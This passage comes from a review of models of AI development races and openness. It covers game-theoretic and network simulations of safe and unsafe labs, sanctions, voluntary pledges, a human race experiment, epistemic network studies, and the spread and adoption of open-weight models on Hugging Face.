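|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − 1/*s* | Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Between the two boundaries | 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe |
| Above 1 − 1/(3*s*) | Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

They call these the innovation zone, the dilemma zone and the compliance zone. The lower boundary comes from comparing a population of safe labs with a population of unsafe ones. Unsafe labs collect the prize *s* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*, so safe labs earn more if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1.

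To find the upper boundary, suppose a lab is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. A safe lab gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe lab gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, in both cases *s* times as fast and with probability 1 − *p*. Safe conduct does better if 1/2 is greater than 3*s*(1 − *p*)/2. Game theorists call the strategy that does better in this comparison risk-dominant, and in a large population copying makes it the more common one in the long run.

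Safe conduct can take a very long time to prevail. At a risk of 90 per cent, which is well inside the compliance zone, a lone safe lab earns only 0.6, while its unsafe rivals earn about 8 from one another. Safe labs do better than unsafe ones only when at least 18 of the 100 labs are safe. With β at 0.1, a lone safe lab leads all the others to become safe about once in 6,600 attempts. The real industry has a handful of leading labs and few occasions to change course, so if it began unsafe it could well stay that way, even at a level of risk where the model predicts safety. Schelling's residents were similarly stuck because nobody gained by moving first.

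### How far the zones depend on the assumptions

Because payoffs are averages per round, finishing early counts as a gain. This makes sense if a lab can go straight on to another race. If labs instead cared about total earnings from a single race, two unsafe labs would split the same prize as two safe ones, and with these numbers they would be better off than safe labs only if the risk were below 1 per cent. The innovation zone would almost disappear, and the dilemma zone would extend from a risk of almost zero to about two-thirds.

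The last column of the table also covers only what the labs earn. Han and colleagues checked that the boundaries of the short race stay the same if a disaster also harms the other labs, but their model doesn't include payoffs for anyone outside the race. An unsafe race in the "innovation zone" could therefore benefit every lab and still harm the public.

Adding labs to each race enlarges the dilemma zone until the compliance zone disappears. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe lab, and that lab wins. Bostrom made the same argument about openness, which he expected to keep more labs near the front of the race.

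Han and colleagues included a lab that is safe in the first round and afterwards copies its rival's last move. In a short race, this strategy makes no difference, although conditional strategies often sustain cooperation in repeated games. Against a rival that is always unsafe, the conditional lab falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up, because both labs are equally fast from then on.

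In a race of a million rounds, the prize is so distant that income from the market matters more. Safe and conditional labs then become common, particularly if customers are likely to find out about unsafe products and reject them. Labs may even take more care than is good for their combined earnings, which reverses the dilemma. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator needs to know whether a race is short or long before deciding what to discourage. The length is hard to know in advance, and labs disagree about it.

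### Labs with unequal connections

In the basic model, every lab is equally likely to meet every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, put the labs on a network and ran the race as an agent-based simulation, because the mathematical shortcuts no longer apply. Each lab starts with a random strategy, safe or unsafe. In each generation, every lab races against all its neighbours and adds up its payoffs. Randomly selected labs then use the Fermi rule, with β = 1, to decide whether to copy a random neighbour's strategy.

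Cimpeanu and colleagues compared three kinds of network:

- a population of 100 labs in which everyone is connected to everyone else;
- a square grid of 1,024 labs with four neighbours each;
- "scale-free" networks of 1,000 labs, which average four neighbours each but include a few hubs with a great many.

They generated ten scale-free networks by each of two methods. In the first, new labs tend to link to labs that already have many links. In the second, each new lab links to two labs that are already linked, so a lab's neighbours are often neighbours of each other. They ran the simulation 25 times on each network, for 10,000 generations each time, and averaged the results.

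The grid gave nearly the same results as the fully connected population. On the scale-free networks, unsafe conduct became much rarer in the dilemma zone of the short race, especially where neighbours were linked to one another. The improvement was greatest when the risk was fairly high, and there was little or none near the bottom of the zone.

The payoffs in the earlier table suggest why hubs matter. An unsafe hub with 40 safe neighbours earns 40 × 61 = 2,440. Its neighbours copy it because it is successful, and once they are all unsafe, its payoff falls to 40 × 31 = 1,240. A safe hub whose 40 neighbours have all copied it earns 40 × 51 = 2,040. Being copied therefore lowers an unsafe hub's payoff but raises a safe hub's. When two such hubs are connected, the unsafe one will probably end up copying the safe one.

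Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some labs permanently safe, whatever they earned, starting with the best connected. At a risk of 50 per cent, converting the hubs sharply reduced unsafe conduct among the rest, and converting less connected labs after that added little. At 10 per cent, where labs earn more by being unsafe, the same policy reduced unsafe conduct much more gradually. They therefore argue that regulators who are unsure of the risk could concentrate on a few influential developers. In the long race, a single permanently safe lab in the largest hub, 0.1 per cent of the population, was usually enough to make every lab safe, even when that lowered the labs' earnings.

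These results depend on how labs measure success. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each lab's payoff by its number of neighbours, most of the benefit of the scale-free networks vanished. In the main version of the model, a lab in 40 races can win 40 prizes, and a neighbour in two races compares itself with that total. A real company that competes in 40 markets has to spread its staff and computing power among them, so reality is probably somewhere between the two versions. A network of a thousand labs is also probably a poor model of the frontier, where there are only a few. The result seems to apply better to the many smaller firms that watch the leading labs.

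### Sanctions and rewards

If copying alone leads to unsafe conduct, safe labs could try to change what their rivals earn. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds two types of lab that do this by changing a rival's speed. Both are always safe and give up some of their own speed to affect a rival's. One type slows down any rival that was unsafe in the previous round, and the other speeds up any rival that was safe.

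Their examples relate closely to openness. A lab might slow a careless rival by reporting it to the authorities, or by refusing to collaborate or share knowledge with it. It might speed up a careful rival by exchanging knowledge or staff with it.

Sanctions can be effective even if they hurt the lab that imposes them as much as its target. Suppose the risk is 60 per cent and a sanction halts both labs. The sanctioning lab loses the 1 per round it spends on precautions, while the unsafe lab gets nothing instead of 61. Two sanctioning labs never need to punish each other, so they earn 51 each, compared with 31 for two unsafe labs. Against an even mixture of the two types, a sanctioning lab therefore does better than an unsafe one. Han and colleagues proved that sanctions this strong make safe conduct spread throughout the dilemma zone. But sanctions also work in the innovation zone, where they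 stop labs from taking risks that would have benefited all of them.

Rewards avoid that problem, and they can make safe development faster as well. The same equations show how large they must be. Say that two safe labs that help each other advance at speed *v* instead of 1, after subtracting the effort of helping, and that neither helps an unsafe rival. If everyone is already safe, a lab gains nothing by turning unsafe as long as

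*v* > 2*s*(1 − *p*)

which is 1.2 at a risk of 60 per cent. For safe conduct to spread from an even mixture, *v* has to exceed 3*s*(1 − *p*), or 1.8. A modest exchange of knowledge might therefore preserve a safe industry, but it would take an enormous one to create it.

Labs can also free-ride on rewards. Suppose safe labs move at a speed of 1, and help adds 0.5 to a rival's speed but slows the helper by 0.1. A safe lab that accepts help without giving any moves at 1.5 while its helper moves at 0.9, so it wins the race. As with the sharing contract among scientists, rewards work only if labs withhold help from those that do not return it.

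### Voluntary commitments

Sanctions do harm in the innovation zone because they apply to labs that never promised to be safe. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models labs that can choose whether to make such a promise. Before each race, two labs can agree to be safe. Making the agreement slightly reduces their payoffs, and it holds only if both accept it. A lab's partner or an outside institution can punish the lab only if it accepted the agreement and then broke it.

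Each lab in the model follows one of five strategies. Some labs pledge, keep their word and punish cheats. Some keep their pledge but leave punishment to others, and some pledge and then cheat. The other two kinds of lab refuse to pledge, and one is always safe while the other is always unsafe. If there is no agreement, the labs that would have kept a pledge are unsafe too.

That last rule removes most of the temptation to be unsafe. At a risk of 60 per cent, an unsafe lab earned 61 against a safe rival in the basic race. Under the rule, if a lab openly refuses to pledge, every rival except the few that are safe unconditionally responds by being unsafe too, and the lab earns 31. Two labs that keep a pledge earn 51 each, less the cost of the agreement. At a risk of 20 per cent, two unsafe labs would earn about 62 each, so they decline to pledge and nobody punishes them.

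Labs that pledge falsely remain a danger because they can still earn a payoff of 61. In one of the cases Han and colleagues computed, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher wins. They found that pledges backed by punishment led to more safety in the dilemma zone than punishment alone, without suppressing risk-taking where it benefits the labs. If an institution does the punishing, labs can no longer leave that burden to one another.

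The scheme is attractive because it relies on labs to recognise when safety is in their common interest, so no regulator has to estimate *s* or *p*. But if most of the harm from a disaster falls on other people, the labs may all decline to pledge when the public would want them to. The model also assumes that a punisher will discover that its partner cheated.

### People in the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested a short version of this race on people. Elias Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company in a single race against one other person. A safe move advanced the company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5, and the payoffs in each round were those of the basic model. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. After every round,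 participants saw both players' moves, earnings, positions and accumulated risks.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a player who was unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 per cent maximum faced a 30 per cent risk.

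The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and the data supported neither. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. From the second round on, players in the two groups chose the unsafe move 56 per cent of the time, and the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers also expected players' general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six coin-toss gambles, to predict unsafe moves, but it did not.

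The researchers added the group with a 10 per cent maximum later, after noticing that players behaved differently from the original model. In that group, 64 per cent of moves were unsafe, significantly more than in the other two. So people responded somewhat to risk, but a nine-fold increase in the maximum reduced the share of unsafe moves by only eight percentage points.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent's last move had been unsafe. The odds were about 2.4 times as high as after a safe move, in a regression that controlled for the player's own last move and position. Players who began with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe moves later.

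Part of the link between a player's choice and the opponent's last move may reflect lasting differences between pairs. A second analysis included a separate general tendency towards unsafe play for each pair. The estimated effect was then less than half as large as in the comparable version of the first analysis, and it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two players influence each other from the start, so it is hard to separate a reaction to the last move from a habit they formed together.

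The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26 per cent lower odds of an unsafe move, so players who were behind were more likely to turn unsafe. This result was barely significant, and was not significant when the regression left out the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, being ahead was instead associated with slightly more unsafe play. A simulation could reasonably include labs that take risks when they fall behind, but this experiment does not establish how strong the effect should be. It also did not vary the competition, since every player had exactly one rival and the same prize.

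### A model fitted to the players

To explain these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies:

| Strategy | First move | Later moves |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Always Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Conditionally Safe | Safe | Copy the opponent's last move |
| Conditionally Antisocial Safe | Unsafe | Copy the opponent's last move |

They calculated each strategy's payoff against each of the others, in most cases by simulating the race 10,000 times, and then let the strategies spread through the Fermi rule and mutation. With strong selection (β = 2), the most common strategy is Always Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the antisocial strategy at 60 per cent, and Conditionally Safe at 90 per cent.

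The antisocial strategy does well because a small lead is enough to win and one unsafe move adds little risk. Against an opponent who is always safe, a single unsafe move in the first of nine rounds gives a lead of half a step, which lasts to the end. The player wins 100 instead of splitting it, at a risk of 60/9, or about 7 per cent. Earlier AI race models did not include this strategy. In the experiment, many people started with an unsafe move and then responded to what their opponent did.

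The model reproduces the general pattern across the three groups, with the 10 per cent group less safe than the other two. This is a lenient test, because the researchers chose the strategies after seeing the data and compared the model with only three typical frequencies of unsafe play. The best fit also required very weak selection (β = 0.01) and a mutation rate of 5 per cent. At that intensity of selection, one player copies another who earned 10 units more only about 52 per cent of the time, so much of the outcome depends on chance and relatively little on payoffs.

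The experiment also did not test whether people copy success. Each participant played one race and never saw how other pairs had fared, so nobody had the information that the Fermi rule requires. The results support giving simulated labs a rule for responding to a direct rival, but a modeller would need other data to determine whether, and how strongly, labs imitate the most successful companies in their industry.

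### Where openness could enter

In their research agenda *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) list the interaction between open-source and proprietary development among the topics still to be modelled. They observe that existing work focuses on races with a single winner, although open and closed models already coexist and serve different customers. The extensions below are inferences from the race models, and nobody appears to have simulated them.

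The simplest is to give labs different starting positions and let openness narrow the gaps. Suppose a safe leader has *R* steps left and is *L* steps ahead. A rival that turns unsafe overtakes it if

*L* < (*s* − 1)*R*

With 20 steps left and *s* at 1.5, a leader ahead by more than 10 can act safely and still be sure of winning, whatever the rival does. If the leader's publications reduce its lead from 12 to 8, acting safely no longer guarantees a win. This is Bostrom's concern expressed in terms of the race model. The inequality also suggests that timing matters, because the same lead is more secure when fewer steps remain.

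Openness about safety techniques would instead lower *s*, by speeding up careful development. If *s* falls from 1.5 to 1.2, the dilemma zone shifts from 33–78 per cent to 17–72 per cent. At a risk of 75 per cent, safe conduct then spreads instead of unsafe conduct. At 25 per cent, unsafe conduct still spreads, but the labs would now be better off if they were all safe, so a pledge becomes worth making.

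A general release of capabilities has a different effect from the selective help in the model of rewards, because careless labs can use it too. If a release speeds up safe and unsafe labs in the same proportion, it multiplies every share of the prize by the same amount, and the boundaries between the zones do not move. Labs would finish sooner but be no more or less safe. A lab that shares only with careful rivals changes the balance, but it has to keep its work closed to everyone else.

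Selective sharing, sanctions and pledges all require labs to know how their rivals behave, and openness about conduct could supply that knowledge. In the experiment, however, players saw every move, and unsafe moves tended to follow unsafe moves. Openness might therefore spread unsafe conduct as readily as safe conduct. A simulation could test this by varying how many rivals can see each lab's conduct.

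Visibility also affects whom a lab can imitate. In Cimpeanu and colleagues' networks, a lab copies only the labs it competes with. Publication would let it learn from labs in other markets or countries, so a simulation of openness needs one network for competition and another for observation. It should also include labs that can see a rival's success but not its precautions. Such a lab might copy the rival's products and pace without its precautions, even if the success depended on them.

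## How knowledge spreads through a network of developers

A lab that copies a successful rival's conduct only needs to know how well the rival is doing, but one that learns from a rival's research also has to judge evidence that may be misleading by chance. Philosophers of science have simulated communities of researchers who learn from one another, and they disagree about whether seeing more of each other's results always helps. Most of this work simulates individual agents, unlike the games about incentives to share, which are solved mathematically. The agents are usually scientists, but they could equally be developers trying out each other's methods.

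### Learning from neighbours' results

Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, simulated researchers who choose between an old method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that the new method is better, and uses the new method if that belief is above one half. After each round, researchers see their own results and those of their neighbours in the network, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Results from the old method provide no evidence about the new one, so if everyone abandons the new method when it is in fact better, nobody can discover the mistake.

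Zollman illustrates the danger with four medical researchers, A to D, whose initial beliefs in a new treatment are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only C and D try it. The treatment really is better, but both experiments come out slightly against it. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each one multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. For D the calculation is:

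- odds before the experiments: 0.66 / 0.34 = 1.94
- odds after both results: 1.94 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.86
- new belief: 0.86 / 1.86 = 0.46

D therefore gives up the new treatment, and so does C. If D had seen only her own result, her odds would have been 1.29 and her belief 0.56, so she would have continued. This would happen if the four formed a ring in the order A, C, B, D, where C and D are not neighbours:

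| | Belief before | Tries the new treatment | Belief after, if all are connected | Belief after, in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.33 | No | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| **B** | 0.49 | No | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **C** | 0.51 | Yes | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| **D** | 0.66 | Yes | 0.46 | 0.56 |

The chance that both experiments mislead is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If both do, the connected group permanently stops researching the better treatment. In the ring, D runs another experiment, and A and B will see the result.

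Zollman then ran larger simulations, 10,000 for each network, in which the new method was always better. A run ended when everyone had gone back to the old method or everyone was more than 99.99 per cent sure of the new one. Researchers in rings found the better method most often, followed by those in "wheels" (rings with one member linked to everybody) and then those in complete networks, where everybody sees everything. Complete networks were much faster. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six researchers. Every six-person network succeeded in 80 to 90 per cent of runs, but the slowest took several times as long as the fastest. Four of the five most reliable had so few links that removing any one would have split the group.

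Sparse networks are more reliable because unlucky results reach fewer researchers. After disappointing results for the new method, about four times as many researchers changed methods in a complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. Good results also spread slowly in a sparse network, so researchers take longer to settle on a method.

### Where the advantage disappears

Zollman set the success rates of the two methods at 50 and 50.1 per cent, and reported that the networks ranked the same for other differences between the rates. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of values and found that the advantage of sparse networks often vanished. With ten researchers each making 1,000 trials per round, rings were less than two percentage points more reliable than complete networks when the better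 method succeeded 51 per cent of the time. There was no difference when it succeeded 52.5 per cent of the time or more.

If a method works 50.1 per cent of the time, about 46 per cent of 1,000-trial batches will produce fewer than 500 successes, wrongly suggesting that the method fails more often than it works. If it works 52.5 per cent of the time, only about 5 per cent of batches will be misleading in this way, so there is little misleading evidence for a sparse network to keep from spreading.

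Larger communities also gain little from sparse links. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, complete networks reached the truth in 99.12 per cent of runs and rings in 100 per cent, but the rings took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete networks. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only if the community is small, the methods are nearly equal and each round produces little data. Even then, they consider other remedies better, such as having researchers keep exploring both methods or setting stricter standards for how much evidence is enough to reject one.

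Sharing results may mislead some AI developers and help others. At the frontier, a handful of labs compare training methods in very expensive runs, and the differences between methods may be small. If every lab dropped a method after the same two disappointing runs, they might never return to it. By contrast, thousands of developers test ways to adapt a small open model. Their experiments are cheap and they have many colleagues, so withholding results would mostly slow them down. A simulation should therefore set the cost and number of experiments before varying how much labs publish.

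### Researchers who look for counterarguments

The researchers in Zollman's model accept every result at face value and take no time to read it. Real researchers often look for an explanation after a setback, and they need time to study other people's work. *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) simulates both features.

Each theory in the model is a branching tree of arguments, and arguments from one theory can attack those of another. A researcher explores one argument at a time and takes 30 rounds to examine it fully. If she finds an attack on it, she searches nearby for an argument that answers the attack. Every few rounds she counts how many arguments in each theory have an answer to every attack she knows of, and she changes theories if her own has fallen too far behind the best.

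Researchers belong to groups whose members share everything every five rounds. At the same intervals, each researcher also shares recent findings with members of other groups, with a probability of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Whoever receives information loses that round of research. Borg and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each combination of settings, with between 10 and 100 researchers and either two or three theories. The results depended on whether each group began on a single theory or was spread over several:

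| Probability of sharing with other groups | Groups that each start on one theory | Groups spread over several theories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Least successful and slowest | Less successful and slower than with sharing |
| 0.3 or 0.5 | Much more successful than without sharing | About as successful as at 1, and about as fast except in large communities |
| 1 | About as successful as at 0.3 or 0.5, but faster | Faster in communities of 70 or 100 |

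Sharing helped even though it used up research time, and full sharing did no harm. Most of the gain in success came from going from no sharing to some sharing. When groups shared nothing with each other, those with several theories did much better than those with only one, because their members could compare theories among themselves.

Borg and colleagues also simulated biased researchers, who report everything except the attacks they find on their own theory. When each group started on one theory and groups shared some information, biased communities were less successful than honest ones. A lab that publishes its successes and hides its failed experiments does something similar.

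These results weaken the case for limiting communication but are not conclusive. A run counted as a success if no rival theory had more researchers than the best one, whereas Zollman required the whole community to find the better method. With 100 runs per setting, a success rate of 90 per cent is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, so the simulation could easily miss a small drop in success caused by full sharing. Borg and colleagues call their simulation a "bookshelf model", too simple to inform real scientific practice.

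### Companies that learn whether to exchange

The researchers in these simulations share knowledge because the modeller programs them to. *The emergence of knowledge exchange*, by Chli and De Wilde, instead simulates a software market in which companies learn for themselves whether sharing is profitable. A typical run has 21 companies, each with a private portfolio of 20 possible products. A product is a string of ten yes-or-no features, and customers have four needs, each described by a string of the same length. A product earns more the more closely it matches a need, and less if many rivals serve that need.

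In each round, a company sells the product that would have earned the most against its rivals' last offers. It improves its other products by combining the features of good ones, making random changes and dropping the worst. It may also swap some products with another company, and each company gives up the products it hands over. Each product is exchanged for one with the same rank in the other company, so one company's fifth-best product is swapped for the other's fifth-best.

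A company bases its decision on its current rank in the market: upper, middle or lower. For each rank it has four rules, which are to seek a swap with an upper, middle or lower company, or not to swap at all. Every rule starts with a strength of 0. After using one, the company changes its strength by

*c* × (payoff − current strength)

where *c* is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and the payoff is the change in the company's earnings since the previous round. It then tends to use the strongest rule for its rank. A swap takes place only if both companies want it.

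On average across 200 experiments with varied settings, companies in the lower and middle ranks learned to exchange, while those at the top learned to avoid it. All preferred partners from the top group. In a separate test with six companies, Chli and De Wilde forced the weaker ones to exchange with each other at set times. The first exchange made little difference, the second raised the weaker companies' earnings and reduced those of the stronger ones, and the third lifted one of the weaker companies into the leading group. Combining two weak portfolios can produce a product that meets a need neither company could serve before. Allowing exchange also spread supply more evenly across customers' needs.

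Laggards share and leaders refuse, as in the race over finished models, but here the rules of exchange almost guarantee it. If two companies swap products of equal rank, the stronger one usually gives up the better product. But a lab that releases its weights keeps its own copy and normally receives nothing directly in return. The learning process also adjusts the strength of a rule even if no willing partner turns up, so a strong preference for top partners doesn't prove that companies gained from trading with them. The method can still carry over to labs, since a simulated lab can start with no view on openness and learn from its own results when to release.

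### Carrying methods between fields

Knowledge may also fail to spread because the people who could use it work in another field. In *Scientific Liquidity Agents*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulate specialists alongside "arbitrageurs", researchers who look for value in moving ideas between fields. The agents, controlled by a language model, can do research, publish, collaborate, adopt a tool or try to replicate a paper. Solving one problem can open up others, sometimes in a different field. A replication's chance of success depends on the paper's clarity and the agent's programming skill, and drops by 20 percentage points if the paper and the agent come from different fields.

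Along with its framework, the paper reports results from only two exploratory runs, each with two arbitrageurs. The first run had eight specialists and produced 68 papers in 100 steps. The second had sixteen specialists and produced 274 papers in 200 steps. The arbitrageurs made contact with every specialist in both runs, but none of these contacts led to a joint paper in the first, and only three pairs wrote together in the second. Agents attempted no replications in the first run. In the second, six attempts reached the final stage and all failed.

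Wu and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that verification, not production, is the bottleneck. By their own formula, the six attempts each had between a 0 and 32 per cent chance of success, so there was about a 37 per cent chance that all six would fail. The two kinds of researcher had wide contact partly because the program steers agents towards new partners of the other kind. The program also never gave the arbitrageurs a research problem, because they have no field of their own. The simulation was not run without arbitrageurs, so it doesn't show whether they help.

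Publishing a method makes it available to everyone, but a developer in another field may need an intermediary to find and adapt it. A model of openness could make methods harder to transfer between more distant fields, and count a method as having spread only when somebody uses it successfully.

### Three rules for adoption

Once a lab has released a model, other developers decide whether to build on it. They usually build on a model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit a particular task. Modellers can represent the decision in several ways, and the choice affects how simulated developers respond to the same release.

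In a contagion model, every adopter makes further adoption more likely. The best-known version is the Bass model, which marketing researchers use to forecast sales. If *F* is the share of developers who have already fine-tuned the released model, each of the others starts this month with probability

*p* + *qF*

where *p* is the chance of starting without any influence from others and *q* is the strength of that influence. With *p* at 1 per cent and *q* at 30 per cent, 1 per cent of all developers start in the first month. When half have already started, another 8 per cent do so in a month, and when nine-tenths have, fewer than 3 per cent do. Total adoption therefore follows an S-shaped curve. Zhang and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Empirically Grounded Agent-Based Models of Innovation Diffusion*, point out that the Bass model treats all people as alike and connected to everyone else. It also needs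 data from around the time adoption takes off, when a forecast is no longer worth much.

Under a threshold rule, a developer adopts a new model only once a certain share of its neighbours have. Zhang and Vorobeychik describe several simulations of farmers who consider a new crop or technique only after enough nearby farms have tried it. Developers might likewise wait until others have written guides and fixed the software. Suppose twelve developers form a ring, and each adopts once half of its neighbours have. If each watches one developer on either side, a single adopter is enough, and all twelve will have adopted after six months. If each watches two on either side, a single adopter is only a quarter of anyone's neighbours, so the model doesn't spread, though two adopters side by side would be enough. More connections always speed up contagion, but under a threshold rule they can stop a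 new model from spreading.

A third approach is to limit how much each developer can absorb. Borg and colleagues did this by making developers give up a round of research to read. Suppose a developer works 20 days a month and needs five to test a new release. Two releases a month leave ten days for its own work, and four leave none, so it has no time to use a fifth, however good it is. Hardware sets another limit, because a developer without enough memory cannot fine-tune a large model no matter how many of its neighbours have done so.

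The choice of rule affects what a lab should do to get its model used. Under contagion, the lab can give the model to a few well-connected developers. With thresholds, it needs a cluster of early users who know each other. If capacity is the constraint, a smaller or better-documented version will increase adoption more than publicity will. The rules can also be combined. For example, developers might hear of a model by contagion but adopt it only if they have time and hardware to spare.

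### How models descend from one another

Hugging Face hosts most openly released models, and many uploaders name the model theirs was made from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these links to draw family trees from 1.86 million models. One tree starts from an IBM language model with 146 descendants over five generations. Only two of the IBM model's 18 direct offspring have offspring of their own.

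The ten largest family trees of models grew along S-shaped curves. This fits contagion, but a threshold rule can produce the same curve if developers have different thresholds, so the curves alone don't show which rule is right. In most trees, many models descend directly from one original, although some lines go nearly 40 generations deep. This broadcast pattern suggests a public source visible to everyone rather than a method passed from neighbour to neighbour. But the trees record only whose weights a developer used, not who recommended them, so word of mouth may matter more than the pattern suggests.

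Adoption is also extremely unequal. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, found that 52 of 4,121 base models, or 1.26 per cent, accounted for 80 per cent of all fine-tuned versions. They adapted a formula for the growth of citations to scientific papers. It gives the number of fine-tuned versions *t* months after release as

e^(λΦ((ln *t* − μ)/σ)) − 1

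Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The "fitness" λ sets the eventual total, while μ and σ determine how soon the growth comes and how long it lasts. Because λ is in the exponent, small differences in it have large effects. Raising a model's fitness from 4 to 6 increases its eventual number of fine-tuned versions from about 54 to about 402.

The formula fits most models well but gives absurd values for some that grew in sudden jumps. Its forecasts may also be unreliable. From 20 days of data, Bhandari and colleagues predicted that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted 2.2 billion downloads for all models on the platform over five years. That study counted only one download per user per day, but even allowing for this, the forecast looks far too high.

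Capacity limits also seem to affect how knowledge spreads. Longpre and colleagues found that the average size of downloaded models grew 17-fold between 2020 and 2025, and that quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, became five times as common. Organisations that compress, adapt and repackage other developers' models have become important intermediaries between the original labs and users. Among models created in the year to August 2025, one such community accounted for 16 per cent of downloads, more than DeepSeek or any other original developer. A simulation with only labs and users would leave out these intermediaries.

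Models derived from other models don't always keep their parents' licences or documentation. Licences differed in about 15 per cent of the 320,065 parent–child pairs that Laufer and colleagues checked, and most of the changes were from restrictive to permissive, even where the original terms may have forbidden it. The child's documentation was about half as long as the parent's. A lab's release terms may therefore have little effect on later generations of models, and a modeller should not assume that those terms carry over.

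### Faster progress and less variety

Fine-tuned models with the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern, because each model would differ from the parent in its own way. Laufer and colleagues infer that developers tend to change models in the same directions, for example from many languages towards English only. They measured resemblance from labels such as language, task and licence, so models that look alike may still differ in what they can do. But the finding suggests that when a hundred developers build on one release, they try fewer than a hundred different approaches.

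They also rarely combine those paths. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) counted 243,502 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face but only 14,455 merged ones, which join the weights of two or more models. Most models had few descendants or none, and much of the network grew from a small set of common ancestors.

Researchers have converged on a few families of models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen made up 49.9 per cent of the open-weight choices in papers that used a single family. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that, despite few recent releases, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma each still accounted for about 10 per cent of new derivatives on Hugging Face, well behind Qwen. Using a common base saves each developer the cost of training its own and lets improvements, tools and test results carry over. But a weakness in the base can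 also spread to thousands of models built on it, and fewer people are trying anything fundamentally different.

Openness can also increase variety. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face. After the release of Stable Diffusion, an open image-generation model, the share of downloads going to models of that type rose from under 1 per cent to 20 per cent within about a year, and hobbyists and online communities began to produce many of the most popular models. Longpre and colleagues estimate that the share going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about a fifth to more than half. People could adapt such a model without being able to train one themselves. A single release can therefore bring in many new developers, though their models still derive from the same original.

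Whether the loss of variety matters depends partly on how developers choose what to copy. In simulations of group problem-solving, *Better than Best* shows that agents who adopt any solution better than their own, picked at random, can outperform agents who always adopt the best one they can see, because the second group converges quickly and may miss something better. League tables that direct everyone to the same top model could have the same effect. Differences in what developers want counteract this. *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* simulates researchers with different standards of success and finds that they do best with constant communication, provided they share every approach they discover, including those they don't value themselves but others may find useful.

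A simulation of openness should measure variety separately from progress, for example by counting the developers who depend on the most popular base model. It should also distinguish releases that include training data, which help others build a different model, from those that only let them adapt the existing one. According to Longpre and colleagues, models with available training data fell from 79 per cent of downloads in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025.

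## Who gains capability when a model is released

Anyone can download an open-weight model, including people who attack computer systems and people who defend them. Which group gains more depends partly on what each could have used without the release. A substitute is another route to a withheld model's capability, such as theft, independent development or a rival's release. If attackers would soon find a substitute, withholding the model delays them only briefly and may leave defenders without a tool they need. Two papers from 2026 model this argument mathematically, with most of their examples from cybersecurity.

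### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the additional harm people could do with an open model compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. They reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found that most had not clearly measured marginal risk.

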